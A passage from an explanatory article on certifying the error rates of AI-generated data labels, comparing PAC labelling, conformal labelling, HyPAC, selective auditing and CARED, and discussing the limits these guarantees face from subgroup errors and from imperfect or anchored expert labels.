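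For proteins, Huang and colleagues tested only conformal labelling. They counted an AlphaFold prediction as correct if its squared error was below a tolerance, and allowed 10% of the accepted predictions to be wrong. The method accepted 27% of the correct predictions with a tolerance of 1, 50% with a tolerance of 4, and 98% with a tolerance of 9.

AI labels don't always save work. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses PAC labelling in a search for ways an AI system can fail. The search needed 3,297 true labels on average with AI labels and 3,045 without them, because some of the permitted error and risk had to cover the AI labeller's mistakes, which left less for the search. A different way of using the AI labels needed only 896 true labels.

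### A guarantee on average

Conformal labelling also starts with an expert-labelled sample. It accepts AI labels in order of certainty for as long as

(estimated wrong AI labels × share of known errors that look at least as certain) / (labels accepted) ≤ target

The numerator estimates how many wrong labels the project has accepted. In the shop's example, 15 of the 200 sampled AI labels with scores up to 0.2 are wrong, or 7.5%, so PAC labelling's threshold is too high for a 5% target among accepted labels. Conformal labelling would accept the messages with scores up to 0.1 and about a quarter of those at 0.2, chosen at random. It would therefore accept about 28% of all messages, compared with 40% under PAC labelling.

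Conformal labelling keeps the error at or below the target on average over many runs, but a project usually runs it once. On MMLU, with a 10% target and a sample of 1,000, the error among accepted labels exceeded 10% in 48% of runs, though it was below 11.4% in nine runs in ten. With a sample of only ten, the error was below 21.4% in nine runs in ten.

A sample without errors shows how much weaker this guarantee is. In one test, Huang and colleagues used 164 programming problems, of which the AI had got one wrong. Whenever the sample of 100 problems contained no errors, the method accepted all 64 remaining answers, including the wrong one. Their error rate was therefore 1.6%, above the target of 1%. By the rule of three, 100 error-free items support only the claim that the error rate is at most 3%.

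### New items and retrained models

The PAC labelling guarantee applies to one dataset and one version of the model. If the shop retrains its model on the 500 sampled messages, the model will probably do better on those messages than on the rest, so the shop can no longer use them to certify the retrained model's labels. It needs a new sample.

It also needs a smaller α, such as 0.5% for each of ten batches, if every batch must meet the target. At α = 0.5%, 15 errors in 500 give a normal bound of 4.97%, which just passes, but an exact bound of about 5.6%, which fails. The normal approximation becomes less reliable as α gets smaller.

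Huang and colleagues tried conformal labelling in a loop that retrained the model on newly labelled handwritten digits after every round. The final error was 5.6%, above the 5% target. One possible reason is that a guarantee for each round's accepted labels doesn't extend to all the rounds combined. Another is that the model and the choice of items changed between rounds, so the sample no longer resembled the remaining items.

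*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee from a fixed dataset to future items from the same source, if the models don't change. It uses two thresholds to divide items between a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person. On a set of mathematics problems, it cut the labelling cost by 78.5% while keeping errors below 5%.

The paper again avoids a correction for multiple tests by relying on errors only increasing with the thresholds. But with two thresholds, the border between safe and unsafe contains many pairs rather than a single point. HyPAC chooses the cheapest pair whose bound passes, so a misleading sample at any of these pairs could lead it to choose an unsafe one. A cautious team could test the chosen pair once on a fresh sample.

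*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani, Zrnic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for items that arrive in a continuous stream, where the model may change at any time. An expert reviews every AI decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-checks a random few above it. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, so the expert reviews more decisions, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly.

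The method limits the share of the AI's errors that go unreviewed. With a 10% limit and spot checks on 5% of confident decisions, an error found in a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below the threshold. This is partly because inverse-probability weighting counts the spot-check error 20 times.

This guarantee needs no assumptions about the data, but it takes effect slowly when errors are rare. The gap between the actual share and the limit is at most

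(1/η + 1/γ) / (expected number of AI errors)

where γ is the spot-check rate and η sets how far the threshold moves. If γ is 5% and η is 0.01, the formula ensures a gap of one percentage point or less only after 12,000 errors. A model that is wrong 2% of the time would have to label 600,000 items first. For such cases, the paper offers a version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all items, as PAC labelling does. With the same settings, its guarantee comes within one point of the target after 12,000 items. The first version also worked better in practice than this worst case suggests, and on standard labelling tasks its error generally stayed close to the target.

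### An acceptable average can hide a bad group

A 5% limit allows 500 wrong labels in the shop's 10,000 messages. If 600 of the messages are complaints about damaged goods, all 500 errors could be among those complaints and the guarantee would still hold. Conformal labelling has the same weakness. On MMLU, it kept errors within its target overall, but not on questions about machine learning.

Running the method separately for each group solves this, but each group then needs its own expert sample. The project team must also know beforehand which group each item belongs to. The shop can't divide its messages by a topic such as "returns", because the topic is what the AI has to predict.

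In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026) developed CARED, a method that gives a separate long-run guarantee for each true label. They tested it on microscope images of tissue, in which an AI proposes a type for every cell. An expert labels a random 10% of each batch, and CARED uses the results to adjust how readily the AI may propose each cell type. It accepts a label only when a single type remains plausible.

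With a 10% error target, as many as 70% of cells needed no expert. Endocrine cells made up only 2% of the cells in the pancreas images, and the AI was unreliable on them, so CARED left almost all of them to people. The guarantee takes longest to become accurate for rare types like these, because few of them appear in the random samples.

Some errors also matter more than others. In the Kenyan records, Lin and colleagues calculated a biodiversity score that can determine payments to landowners. The experts' corrections to the original labels lowered the score from 8.16 to 4.94. Labelling cattle as a lion adds a rare species to the count, while confusing two common species may hardly change the score. A project that relies on such a score needs a bound on the score itself.

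### The expert's label is only a reference

All these guarantees treat the expert's label as the truth. If the expert would be wrong on a share *h* of the dataset, the true error could be as high as ε + *h*, because a wrong final label either differs from the expert's or repeats the expert's mistake. For example, if the guarantee is 5% and the expert's error rate is 7%, the true error could be as high as 12%.

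*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) documents such mistakes in the reference labels of well-known image collections, and Towards Data Science reports that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. An experiment that meets a 5% target on ImageNet has therefore shown agreement with ImageNet's reference labels, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

An anchored or tired expert does more damage, because the same lapses affect both the sample and the later review. Suppose the shop's employees see the model's suggestions throughout and overlook half of the wrong ones. Up to a score of 0.4, they record 17 errors in the sample instead of 34. The bound is then 4.7%, so the shop accepts every AI label with a score up to 0.4, though wrong labels among them make up about 6.8% of the dataset.

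The employees then review the remaining messages and again overlook half of the errors, which adds another 8.6%. The shop ends up with about 15% wrong labels, although its calculated upper bound is 5%. A larger sample would make the bound more precise, but the bound would still leave out the errors that the employees overlook.

If the expert labels the sample without seeing the AI's suggestions, those suggestions can't affect the bound. A second expert can check for other mistakes. The later review needs the same precautions, since its labels also count as correct. Gibbs and colleagues list expert error as an open problem for their method.

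The screen Zhang and colleagues designed for CARED outlines each sampled cell in the colour of the type the AI chose, and the expert changes the label if it looks wrong, so the check is not blind. Their main experiments couldn't show whether seeing the AI's choice biases experts towards it, because no expert took part and the reference labels came from measurements of gene activity.
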